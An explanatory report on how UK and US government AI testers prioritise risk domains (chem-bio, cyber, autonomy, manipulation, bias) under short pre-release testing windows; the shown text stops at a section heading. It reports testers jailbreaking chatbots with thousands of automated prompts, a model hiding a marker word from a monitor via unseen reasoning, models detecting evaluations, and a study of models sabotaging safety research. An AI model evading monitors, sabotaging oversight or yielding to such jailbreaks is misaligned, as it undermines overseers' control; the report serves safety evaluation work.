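# How government AI testers choose which risks to test first when time is short

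## How governments test AI models before release, and why they must choose

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, sometimes give a government body access to a new model shortly before release for a pre-deployment test. Government staff try to find out whether the model could do serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and report their findings to the company.

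Two government bodies do the testing discussed here. One is the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The other is part of the US Commerce Department. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report uses "CAISI" for all three periods.

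Both bodies could spend months testing a single model, but they usually get days, so they have to decide which dangers to look at first. They have mostly started with weapons, hacking and models that escape human control, though their order has changed since 2023.

### Two small offices without a veto

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In mid-2026 it reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

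CAISI is much smaller. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), published in November, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's budget. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported in July that the amount had not changed for three fiscal years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, also from July, puts the UK body's funding at almost six times CAISI's. The two ratios are probably compatible. Transformer counts about $15 million for CAISI in 2026 because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million federal loan, and the UK body's £66 million is worth about $88 million.

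Staff numbers are harder to establish. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, gives no headcount on its official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Transformer estimates that UK AISI has more than three times as many people as CAISI. If UK AISI has about 100 staff, CAISI has a little over 30 at most.

With that staff, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST figures reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). The count doesn't distinguish a quick benchmark run from a week of expert probing, so it shows little about how thorough the evaluations were.

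Government testers depend on companies' goodwill for access to their models. NIST calls CAISI's agreements with developers voluntary. Those signed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow tests before and after public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, which cites the Financial Times and its unnamed sources. Two weeks later, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that OpenAI and Anthropic might keep their next models from the institute. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the non-profit evaluator METR, said of the companies that "you have to stay on their good side,"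 as quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

Neither body can block a release. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers, as Transformer notes, and no law requires US agencies or companies to act on CAISI's findings. The US Commerce Department did restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models through export controls in 2026, but CAISI's own evaluations seem to have had little influence on that decision. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still asking for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported.

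### The risk domains

Testers divide possible harms into risk domains, each a class of harm that they test as a unit.

Chem-bio is the risk that a model helps someone make or use chemical or biological weapons. The worry is mostly that the model would supply know-how. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the technical report published alongside the model) describes a chain of difficult steps that often fail, any of which a model might make easier. Nuclear and radiological risk is the same risk for nuclear explosives and devices that spread radioactive material. Developers often group all of these as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

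Cyber risk is the risk that a model helps people attack computer systems or carries out the attack itself. Anthropic distinguishes between the risk that unskilled groups launch more attacks against poorly defended targets and the risk that a state with few resources begins to operate like the best state hacking teams.

Autonomy risk is the risk that a model acts harmfully without human direction or escapes human oversight. It covers both what a model can do, such as copying itself to another machine, and what it tends to do when it has the chance. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) studied such tendencies by placing four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants and checking whether they would sabotage safety research.

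Manipulation and other societal harms are the most loosely defined group. UK AISI studies how people could use AI to shift others' views and reduce their autonomy, and how critical sectors might cope as AI spreads through them. The categories overlap slightly, since the institute classes a model's own ability to manipulate people under AI autonomy. NIST describes CAISI's work more narrowly, mentioning "demonstrable risks" and giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples.

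### Why a single test takes so long

Testers run two kinds of test in most of these domains. A capability test measures the most a model could do for a user without any restrictions. A safeguards test measures how hard it is to get past the refusals and filters that stop a released model from giving dangerous help. The result of one test may not indicate the result of the other, since a model that refuses nothing may be unable to give useful help, and a highly capable model may have a filter that can be bypassed in an afternoon.

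The two jobs often need different versions of the model as well. For capability tests, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's account in Edwards. Testers can't use those models to judge the safeguards, because that requires the protections the company plans to release. Anthropic accordingly lists safeguards separately from CBRN capabilities, cyber capabilities and misalignment (roughly, a model's pursuit of aims that nobody gave it) in describing what UK AISI and CAISI examined in Opus 4.5.

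A safeguards test can involve repeated attempts to get past a model's refusals. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026, describes four UK AISI experts asking a chatbot for anthrax instructions. It refused, so they ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The company then tries to fix the weakness and reports back. Someone should then check the fix, which takes more of the time before release.

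Capability tests are slow for a different reason. A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, or that the tester hasn't found the right way to ask. To make the second explanation less likely, testers use elicitation, which means trying to draw out the skill with better prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. In its own cyber tests on Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave the model a code editor and standard hacking tools, and counted a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded.

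Another of Anthropic's tests on the same model shows how much the set-up matters. Opus 4.5 had to output a marker word at least once across a set of runs, but so rarely that a monitor reading a tenth of the transcripts would miss it. It failed when the number of runs was more than trivially small. When Anthropic let it reason where the monitor could not see, it succeeded 63.3% of the time over 1,000 runs. Anthropic considers allowing this unrealistic for current models, but a tester who tried only the first set-up would have missed the ability.

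For chemical and biological risks, the most direct test is slower still, because it needs people. It measures uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with other available tools, such as web search. In one trial described in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic gave twenty molecular biologists with PhDs up to 20 hours over three days to design new biological workflows. One group had the model and the other had only the internet. Experts then graded the reports. Results are also sensitive to how much time participants have. In a separate virology trial, participants had two days with Claude Opus 4, four with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6, and Anthropic warns that some of the difference in scores may come from the difference in time.

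Another problem with testing what a model tends to do is that the model may detect the test. When UK AISI showed Opus 4.6 pairs of conversations and asked which was the evaluation, the model picked correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. Clean results from such a model are hard to interpret, and more realistic scenarios take time to build. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, saw so many remarks from Opus 4.6 about being tested that it gave no formal assessment, judging that useful experiments would take too long to develop.

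### How long testers actually get

The testing window is the time between a tester's first access to a model and the last date when the findings can still affect the release. Almost nobody publishes its length, though developers occasionally publish the number of days of testing or the date of first access.

The fullest collection comes from a blogger, miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, who drafted it with an AI model and spot-checked it, so its entries need some caution. Anthropic's system cards confirm the four most useful ones directly. For the two government bodies the record is short:

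| Model and release date | Tester | Time on record | Subject of the test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | First access seven days before release | Misalignment | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days, from 13 November | Misalignment | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of attempts to draw out dangerous help | Biology | Anthropic |
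| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Misalignment | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | Biology | Anthropic |

Two tests of two models are too few to show a trend in the fall from eight days to three. The figures also cover only part of the work. The two bodies also tested Opus 4.5 for cyber capabilities and safeguards, but Anthropic's list of those tests gives no dates. In both UK tests, the institute had an early snapshot of the model, and for Opus 4.6 it had to confirm afterwards that its conclusions also seemed to hold for the final version.

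miclchen's list gives no duration for either government body's tests of OpenAI's and Google's models, and none for any government tester before September 2025. Its figures for private evaluators give some idea of what was normal. In 2024 METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview before its evaluations ended. It had seven days with GPT-4.5 in early 2025 and three weeks for GPT-5 that summer. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, tested GPT-5.5 over eight days in April 2026. These figures are not exact, since OpenAI put METR's work on o3 and o4-mini at 15 days, while METR called it three weeks. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of the serious risks it covers. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, about a seventh of that.

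Press reports suggest that testing windows are shrinking. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting days instead of the weeks they used to get, through a rate-limited connection shared with other testers. Axios did not name them or say that any worked for a government, so this is weaker evidence than the system cards. UK AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after Anthropic announced it in April 2026, but that widely reported interval does not show when the institute first had access.

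The public record of government testing may get thinner. The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, according to Transformer, and the Associated Press found that the centre had not resumed by November. Outside testers could in principle get more time by starting while a model is still in training. OpenAI promised in September 2026 to allow this, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

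### Four possible explanations

A tester with a week or less can test one domain thoroughly or several superficially. Four explanations could account for which domains testers choose first, and more than one may be true.

The simplest reason to test one risk before another is mandate. Government bodies work on what ministers, presidents and legislators tell them to, so the order of tests should change when those instructions change, even if the models have not.

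A second possible basis for choosing is secret knowledge. Governments know things about weapons and hostile states that companies do not, and cannot legally share them. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings and bring in evaluators from other agencies through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. On this basis, government testers would start with the risks where classified knowledge most affects the result, and skip those an outside academic could test equally well.

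Or the developers may set the order, perhaps unintentionally. Many of them publish a threshold framework, a policy that names the capability levels at which the company must add protections. The company must act if testers show that a model has reached one of those levels, but it can treat evidence of a harm the policy doesn't cover as only advice. Testers who want the company to act on their few days of work would then follow its list and concentrate on whichever level the next model seems likely to cross.

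Under the last explanation, governments would spend the few days before release testing for harms that are hard to undo and that nobody else can test for well. Some other harms build up slowly enough for a government to measure them after release and correct course, and developers or private evaluators can run some tests without help. Which harms need testing before release depends partly on when harm can begin. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued in July 2026 that a capable misaligned model would do its damage during training or internal testing, before any period of pre-release government testing begins.

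## The UK institute's first list of risks, 2023 to 2025

UK AISI has explained several times how it chooses its risk domains, and the explanation has changed. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out the very wide brief it started with in November 2023. The paper came from DSIT, the science department, which ran the institute at the time. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, according to the AI Security Institute's official page.

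Ministers listed four areas for early tests. One was how a model could help people with bad intentions in areas such as cybercrime, biology, chemistry, weapons and mass disinformation. Another was societal impacts, including psychological harm, manipulation, loss of privacy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The other two were the strength of a model's safeguards and the loss of human control.

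The same paper contained two hints of how the list might shrink. Ministers wrote that only governments can run tests related to national security, because they need very sensitive knowledge. Ministers also wanted the institute to avoid duplicating others' work. For societal impacts, they named several British bodies whose work it could build on, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Turing Institute. They expected some tests of societal impacts to happen after release, using data on how people use the models.

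### February 2024: what the institute was able to test

The AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI was then called, published its first criteria for choosing risks on 9 February. It said it would start with risks that were "both significant and plausible", in areas where it had built up its own skills or could work with a partner that had them. Before a model's release, it would concentrate on the areas where it could add the most value. It chose misuse (meaning chemical, biological and cyber), societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards.

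"Plausible" was a fairly generous test, since a domain could qualify even if current models mostly failed at it. For chem-bio, the institute's own researchers had put 101 microbiology questions to a series of models, and accuracy rose steeply, from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Answering questions is still a long way from making a weapon. The cyber evidence was thinner. Experts at the security company Trail of Bits split an attack into separate tasks and compared models' performance with that of experts. They judged that models might speed up a novice on a limited number of tasks, but they had no group of novices working without a model for comparison. For autonomy, the institute showed work by METR in which an AI agent researched a student and drafted an email to steal the student's login details, then got stuck setting up an account to send it from.

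The risks that the criterion excluded are harder to identify. The institute said it was surveying other risks and would build the capacity to work on them, but didn't name them. Nuclear and radiological weapons are not on the list, and the institute didn't explain why.

The condition about skills probably mattered more. UK AISI had two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations at the time, and the partners' specialities match the list closely. Trail of Bits worked on cyber and Faculty AI on safeguards, while METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research contributed demonstrations on autonomy. The four explanations in the previous section don't quite cover the tendency of a new team to test what it or its partners already know how to test, whatever ministers or developers would like.

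Bias also met this condition. The institute had built a test in which a model gave career advice to fictional teenagers who differed in sex or in their parents' jobs. When a teenager interested in French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74% of the time. The test needed only written prompts and produced a clear result, so a lack of skill can't explain why bias later disappeared from the institute's work.

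Societal impacts may have started to drop out of the institute's testing quite soon. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, describes its first published round of tests. Staff had tested publicly available models the month before for cyber, chemical and biological risks, safeguards and autonomy, and the report mentions no tests of societal impacts. This is weak evidence about the institute's tests before release, because it comes from a single exercise on released models and the institute keeps many of its other results confidential. By then, however, the institute's advisers did lean towards security. Its external board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser, alongside technical specialists.

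### October 2024: the greatest harm, and what only a government can do

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an October 2024 blog post by the AI Security Institute, contains the second set of criteria. The institute's rule of thumb was now to focus on "critical risks with the greatest potential for harm". It also favoured areas where government has special expertise, such as national security, and areas where its work would not duplicate efforts elsewhere.

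The wording no longer mentioned plausibility. A rule based on potential harm favours risks with a terrible worst case, such as chem-bio and autonomy, even if the evidence for them is slight. It counts against harms that are frequent but small each time. Biased career advice given to millions of teenagers might add up to a great deal of damage, but the institute did not explain how it would weigh that against a small chance of an epidemic.

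Government expertise matters most for chemical, biological and cyber risks. UK AISI tries to design each test around a specific path from a model's ability to real harm, and it noted that working out these paths often takes highly sensitive information about methods and the people who might use them. A university can't get that information, but it can recruit volunteers and measure whether a chatbot changes their minds.

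UK AISI's wish to avoid duplication should have counted against autonomy, since METR and Apollo Research were already testing for it, but the institute kept it anyway. The institute seems to have weighed its criteria against one another, with the size of the possible harm counting most. It published no weights for the criteria and did not rank the domains it chose.

The list had the same four headings as in February, but the contents of "societal impacts" had changed. The institute now included whether AI can manipulate people's beliefs and whether AI gives safe advice, and said the team had begun to consider criminal misuse and social destabilisation. It did not mention bias, and four months later the government announced that bias was no longer a focus.

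Neither document shows much sign that the developers' own thresholds set the order. The February list drew on talks with industry and academia, so companies may have had some influence. But by October the institute was working on its own capability thresholds, and it hoped eventually to define in advance which test results would count as crossing one.

### The three levels of testing

Choosing domains still leaves the question of how much time each one gets. In the same post, the AI Security Institute described a pilot scheme with three levels of testing:

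1. **Light.** Staff run automated tests across many areas. The model answers questions or carries out tasks on a computer, and software scores the results, often with another AI model as the marker. The tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
2. **Standard.** If the light tests suggest a relevant jump over the best earlier models in a domain of concern, staff tailor their elicitation to the new model by hand, devise new attacks and look closely at individual successes and failures. They may bring in some expert red-teaming, in which specialists spend time with the model trying to get dangerous help from it. This takes one to two weeks.
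3. **Elevated.** If there is a very large jump, or the standard tests turn up something worrying, the institute moves to full expert red-teaming and sometimes to studies of human uplift. This takes several weeks.

Testers examine a domain more intensively when a result is concerning or surprising. If the result is unremarkable, the domain stays at the light level, and testers can spend the remaining time elsewhere.

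Doing all three levels in sequence would take more than a month. In the windows of a few days described earlier, the institute can often finish the light tests and perhaps start the standard ones. UK AISI called the scheme an "ideal end state", and it was considering doing most of its testing on earlier models similar enough to the final one.

To save time, the institute also designs its tests before it gets the model. Staff write up the methods, the scoring and a draft of the report, and senior researchers review them in advance. This is sensible, but it means the institute has largely settled what it can test before testing begins. If a new model shows an ability that nobody had prepared for, staff would have to build a test for it during the few days they have.

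### An invented example with ten days

The numbers in this example are invented. UK AISI has not published any like them. Suppose that one team has ten working days and five domains to cover. It gives each domain three values:

- *Severity* is how much harm would follow, out of 100, if a danger in the model went unnoticed.
- *Chance* is the probability that the model has a danger serious enough to change a decision if someone found it. The developer might strengthen a filter, for instance, or delay the release.
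- *State advantage* is the share of such dangers that the developer's own tests would miss and a thorough government test would catch.

Multiplying the three gives a score for how much a perfect government test of that domain would be worth.

| Domain | Severity | Chance | State advantage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chem-bio | 100 | 10% | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Cyber | 50 | 20% | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Autonomy | 80 | 10% | 0.3 | 2.4 |
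| Manipulation | 30 | 10% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Bias | 10 | 20% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | | 13.2 |

Chem-bio comes clearly first because of the government's secret knowledge. Without that advantage, chem-bio and cyber would tie at 10 points each, and autonomy would be close behind at 8. Bias comes last even though a test of it is twice as likely to change a decision as a test of chem-bio.

The simplest plan is to spend two days on each domain. If testers find a real danger 40% of the time with two days of work, the plan is worth 40% of 13.2 points, or about 5.3.

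The other plan follows the institute's rule. The team spends one day on light tests in each of the five domains, then gives the remaining five days to whichever domain produced a surprising result. If none did, chem-bio gets them because it has the highest score. Suppose that a light test flags a real danger 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm, and that five more days of testing confirm a real danger 90% of the time. Suppose also that the model has a danger in at most one domain.

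Chem-bio gets the five days of deeper work whether or not the light test flags a danger, so it is worth 90% of 6.0 points, or 5.4. In the other four domains, the light test must flag a danger before the deeper work can confirm it. Both happen 63% of the time, so these domains are worth about 4.5 of their combined 7.2 points. The whole plan is worth 9.9 points, nearly twice as much as dividing the time equally.

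This makes the second plan look slightly better than it would be in practice. One day is less than the few days UK AISI allows for light tests, and five days is at the short end of its standard level. Real teams are also specialised, so a biologist who is free on day six can't take over the cyber work.

The bigger problem is that a light test can miss something. Suppose the model poses a cyber danger that the automated tests don't find, perhaps because nobody tried the right prompt. The team sees nothing surprising, so it spends its five remaining days on chem-bio, where there is nothing to find. The developer then gets a reassuring cyber result based on one day of automated tests. If the team had split its time equally between the risks, it would have spent a second day on cyber and might have found the danger.

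If the light tests flag fewer than about 44% of real dangers, equal shares would catch more in every domain except chem-bio. At 20%, the second plan would find only 18% of cyber dangers, compared with 40% under equal shares. Its total would still be higher, at 6.7 points, but 5.4 of those would come from chem-bio, which gets the extra days whenever the light tests find nothing. The light tests would barely affect the choice, and the team would mostly be testing the domain it had already decided was the most important.

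Nobody has published how often UK AISI's light tests miss dangers. In October 2024 the institute listed missed dangers as an open question, and said that light tests have low accuracy and give little confidence that they show the most a model can do. It had also found that a model's performance can vary greatly between different kinds of cyber task, so a poor score on one kind doesn't guarantee poor scores on the others. By 2025 it had more than 80 automated cyber tests but still thought that such rapid tests often understated what a skilled attacker could get from a model. It therefore also used expert probing, in which cyber and AI specialists work on the model together. A team worried about misses could reserve a day or two for expert probing in a domain where the light tests found nothing, though it would then have less time for the domain that looked worst.

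### The renaming of February 2025

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would instead study "the most serious risks". Ten days later Kyle (2025) used slightly wider wording in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, saying the institute would not focus on "issues such as" bias and freedom of speech.

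At the same time, the government added a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not they were openly available.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, made the main case against the change. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he objected that the government was leaving aside harms it had promised its own institute would tackle. Rishi Sunak, who founded that institute as prime minister, had said it would explore every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme. Birtwistle pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and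 warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. According to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he accepted that national security is an essential duty of government but said there was still a need to understand how AI affects inequality, jobs and the environment.

Another critic, Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the American research group AI Now Institute, worried about the quality of the security work. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, she feared that superficial checks could pass AI systems that were not ready for military use. She wanted testing kept separate from industry partnerships, and the government had announced one with Anthropic in the same press release. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster AI adoption, thought the institute was already too preoccupied with risk. In ITIF's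 *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti, the Center's head of digital policy, suggested an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using AI.

The first of the government's three replies was that not much had changed. Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. In a written statement to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), Kyle said the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on". This is about right for late 2024, when bias had already gone from the institute's published list, but not for the institute's first months, when ministers had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the things to test and staff had built a test for them.

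Kyle's second reply to Onwurah was that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to help organisations adopt AI safely. He didn't claim that either programme tests new models for bias before release, and he didn't name another that would.

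The third was about who should decide what counts as bias or discrimination. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's staff were not deciding this, and that they were scientists and should not be politicians. This is a reasonable worry about a testing body's public standing. But the career-advice test only measured how much the advice changed with the parents' jobs, and ministers could have decided whether the difference was acceptable. Ministers face a similar choice with biology, where scientists can measure how much a model helps but someone still has to decide how much help is too much.

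The published record suggests that UK AISI had turned away from bias before Kyle told it to, for reasons consistent with its own criteria. His announcement made the change official and harder to reverse. The government's instructions had more effect on what the institute added. Fraud, like biased advice, usually does limited damage in each case and can be measured after release, so the size of the harm doesn't obviously explain why fraud got a new team and bias was dropped. But the government can draw on the police and the Home Office for fraud, and ministers had chosen to present the institute as a protection against crime.

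### The research agenda of May 2025

The third set of criteria appeared on 6 May 2025, a date given in techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), in the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*. The institute said that it considers several factors, among them:

- whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security;
- whether the most advanced AI makes the risk particularly worse;
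- whether a government-backed research body is the best place to work on solutions.

The "or" in the first factor means that a risk can qualify by threatening national security or by causing widespread harm, even if it doesn't do both.

The second factor is new. It favours dangers that grow as models improve, such as hacking and escape from human control, and counts against harms that older models cause just as well. This gives bias a low priority. When UK AISI repeated an earlier study of image models in 2023, it found that newer models made better pictures but still reproduced stereotypes. There was no sign that better models made the problem worse. The factor also fits poorly with sexual abuse images of children, which the institute was exploring as a new area, because offenders don't necessarily need the most advanced models to make them. That topic had come with the Home Office partnership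 in February, which again suggests that the institute was following ministers' instructions.

The third factor, which combines government expertise with the wish to avoid duplication, has lasted. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, still advised the institute to concentrate on work where it adds unique value. They attributed its trouble getting models in September 2026 to a reported White House request that the leading American developers withhold them until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, which was long enough to miss a whole testing window.

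The agenda has six risk domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Dual-use science, which now includes chem-bio, means scientific skill that could also help someone cause harm. UK AISI left the details of this work out of the agenda, so outsiders can't tell what it tests for in the domain where its secret knowledge probably matters most.

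Despite the new name, two of the six domains, human influence and societal resilience, concern society at large. Human influence includes manipulation and emotional attachment to chatbots. Societal resilience, which was new in 2025, includes over-reliance on AI and disruption to the labour market. The inclusion of the labour market partly answers Birtwistle's point about jobs. Inequality, the environment and bias did not get domains of their own.

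The institute's methods suggest which domains compete for testing time in the days before release. For cyber misuse, criminal misuse and autonomous systems, it describes testing models both before and after release. Some of these tests are quick. To test for criminal misuse, staff wrote questions asking for help with crimes such as embezzlement, reworded them many times, and used another model to sort the answers into substantial help, insubstantial help and refusals. For human influence, the institute relies mainly on laboratory studies with human volunteers, and for societal resilience it planned interviews, case studies and data on how organisations use AI. It does not describe pre-release tests for either domain. Most of that work could not be done in a week, and much of it needs a model that people are already using.

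## How the US divided testing between open and secret agencies, 2024 to 2026

UK AISI mostly drew up its own list of risks. In the US, the White House drew up a list in 2024 and divided it among several agencies, partly by how much secrecy each risk required.

### The memorandum of October 2024

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made CAISI the government's main point of contact with AI developers and assigned it to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of the most advanced models before release. These tests would cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". Other agencies would run classified tests in their own fields. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, would test for cyber risks.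 The Energy Department, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, would test for nuclear and radiological risks, and CAISI was not to test for nuclear risks itself.

Biden signed the memorandum on 24 October 2024 and set the deadlines as a number of days from then, which gives these dates:

| Risk domain | Agency | Setting | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, chem-bio and autonomy | CAISI | Unclassified | Test at least two models before release | 22 April 2025 |
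| Cyber | NSA | Classified | Become able to run rapid tests | 21 February 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department | Classified and unclassified | Become able to run rapid tests | 21 February 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department | Classified and unclassified | Finish first evaluations of a model | 22 April 2025 |
| Chem-bio | Energy Department, Department of Homeland Security and CAISI | Classified | Write a plan for future tests | 22 May 2025 |
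| Chem-bio | Energy Department | Classified | Set up a pilot project | 21 July 2025 |

Classified chem-bio testing was well behind the rest. The NSA and the Energy Department were supposed to be ready for cyber and nuclear tests three months before even a plan for chem-bio testing was due. Biden gave no reason, but he told the Department of Homeland Security to help judge whether the proposed classified tests were feasible. Officials may not have known yet how to build them.

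Autonomy was on the list, but only CAISI had instructions to test for it, so the testing could lapse if CAISI dropped it. Cyber and chem-bio each had an open tester and at least the promise of a secret one. The memorandum also defined autonomy fairly narrowly. In the first round of tests, CAISI had to find out whether a model could carry out malicious acts on its own or automate the building of other dangerous models. Biden did not mention what a model tends to do when nobody is directing it.

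CAISI could also test, "as appropriate", for risks to civil rights, including discrimination and bias. UK AISI had left bias off its published list that same month.

Every deadline fell after Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, so the administration that wrote the list never had to carry it out. Trump left the memorandum in force for more than 16 months, then rescinded it and its "associated guidance" on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the old memorandum was outdated, burdened the government's use of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the government dependent on single suppliers. The complaint about ideology might cover the tests for bias, but neither it nor the complaint about suppliers has much to do with tests for weapons or hacking.

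Trump's replacement is mainly about how the military and intelligence agencies buy and use AI. It assigns no risk domains for testing models before their public release, and it is not addressed to the commerce secretary, who oversees CAISI. It requires the NSA and the director of national intelligence to produce standard testing methods within 120 days. It also calls for AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and correct them when necessary. It therefore keeps a concern close to autonomy, but for the systems the government itself uses. A classified annex may go further.

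Three days earlier, Trump had issued an executive order on frontier models that moved classified cyber testing to the NSA. *What Trump's Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean* (DeCesare, 2026) describes the two documents as a dual-track strategy, in which one promotes AI in defence and the other sets up a framework for assessing frontier models.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

The 2024 memorandum made CAISI, a small office within a standards agency, responsible for testing AI for biological, chemical and hacking risks, although most of the government's experts on those subjects worked elsewhere. Four weeks later, CAISI set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to draw on their expertise.

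CAISI chairs the taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists founding members including the Defense Department (with the NSA), the Department of Homeland Security (with its cyber defence agency), and the National Institutes of Health. The Energy Department brought ten of its national laboratories, including the Pacific Northwest laboratory, which announced its membership in December 2024 (PNNL, 2024). By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies.

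Members lend CAISI their experts and equipment, help to develop new tests, and take part in joint red-teaming. If CAISI's staff find that a model answers difficult questions about a dangerous chemical, they can ask a weapons chemist whether the answers would help someone overcome a real obstacle or only repeat what is in a textbook. CAISI has about 30 people, so it could not employ a specialist for every such question.

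The taskforce's published list of fields includes nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities "and more". It doesn't mention autonomy, possibly because of who joined. The members could supply weapons scientists, cyber defenders and medical researchers, while much of the experience of testing for autonomy was in private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research.

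### What secret knowledge adds

Some of these agencies' secret knowledge is about which steps stop attackers. Suppose a weapons project has ten difficult steps, and almost every group fails at the same one. A model that helps with the other nine would score 90% on a test covering all ten but make little difference, while a model that helps only with the step where groups fail would score 10% and be much more dangerous. A government that has built such weapons or investigated failed attempts may know which step matters. Outsiders have to infer this from published accounts, which may be incomplete or wrong.

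Intelligence agencies may also know who is trying to build weapons, and what skills and equipment they have. A model's advice might be useless to a state laboratory that already knows it and to an amateur who can't act on it, but valuable to a group in between. Under Biden's division of the work, the Department of Homeland Security was to provide this kind of threat information for chemical and biological tests and help interpret the results.

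Marking a test also requires the correct answers, and in this field a list of them may amount to a set of instructions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, has a group working on AI and nuclear risk. According to the Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, it releases material only after expert review, because publications about creating nuclear or radiological threats could themselves be hazardous. For nuclear weapons, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 also restricts who may see certain information, so a company's own staff ordinarily can't check a model's answers against it.

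Secrecy makes the results harder to use. If a government tells a developer that its model failed a classified test but can't say which questions it got wrong, the developer has little idea what to fix. Outside scientists also can't check whether the questions were good, so a badly designed test could keep producing reassuring results for years.

### Nuclear risk, the clearest case

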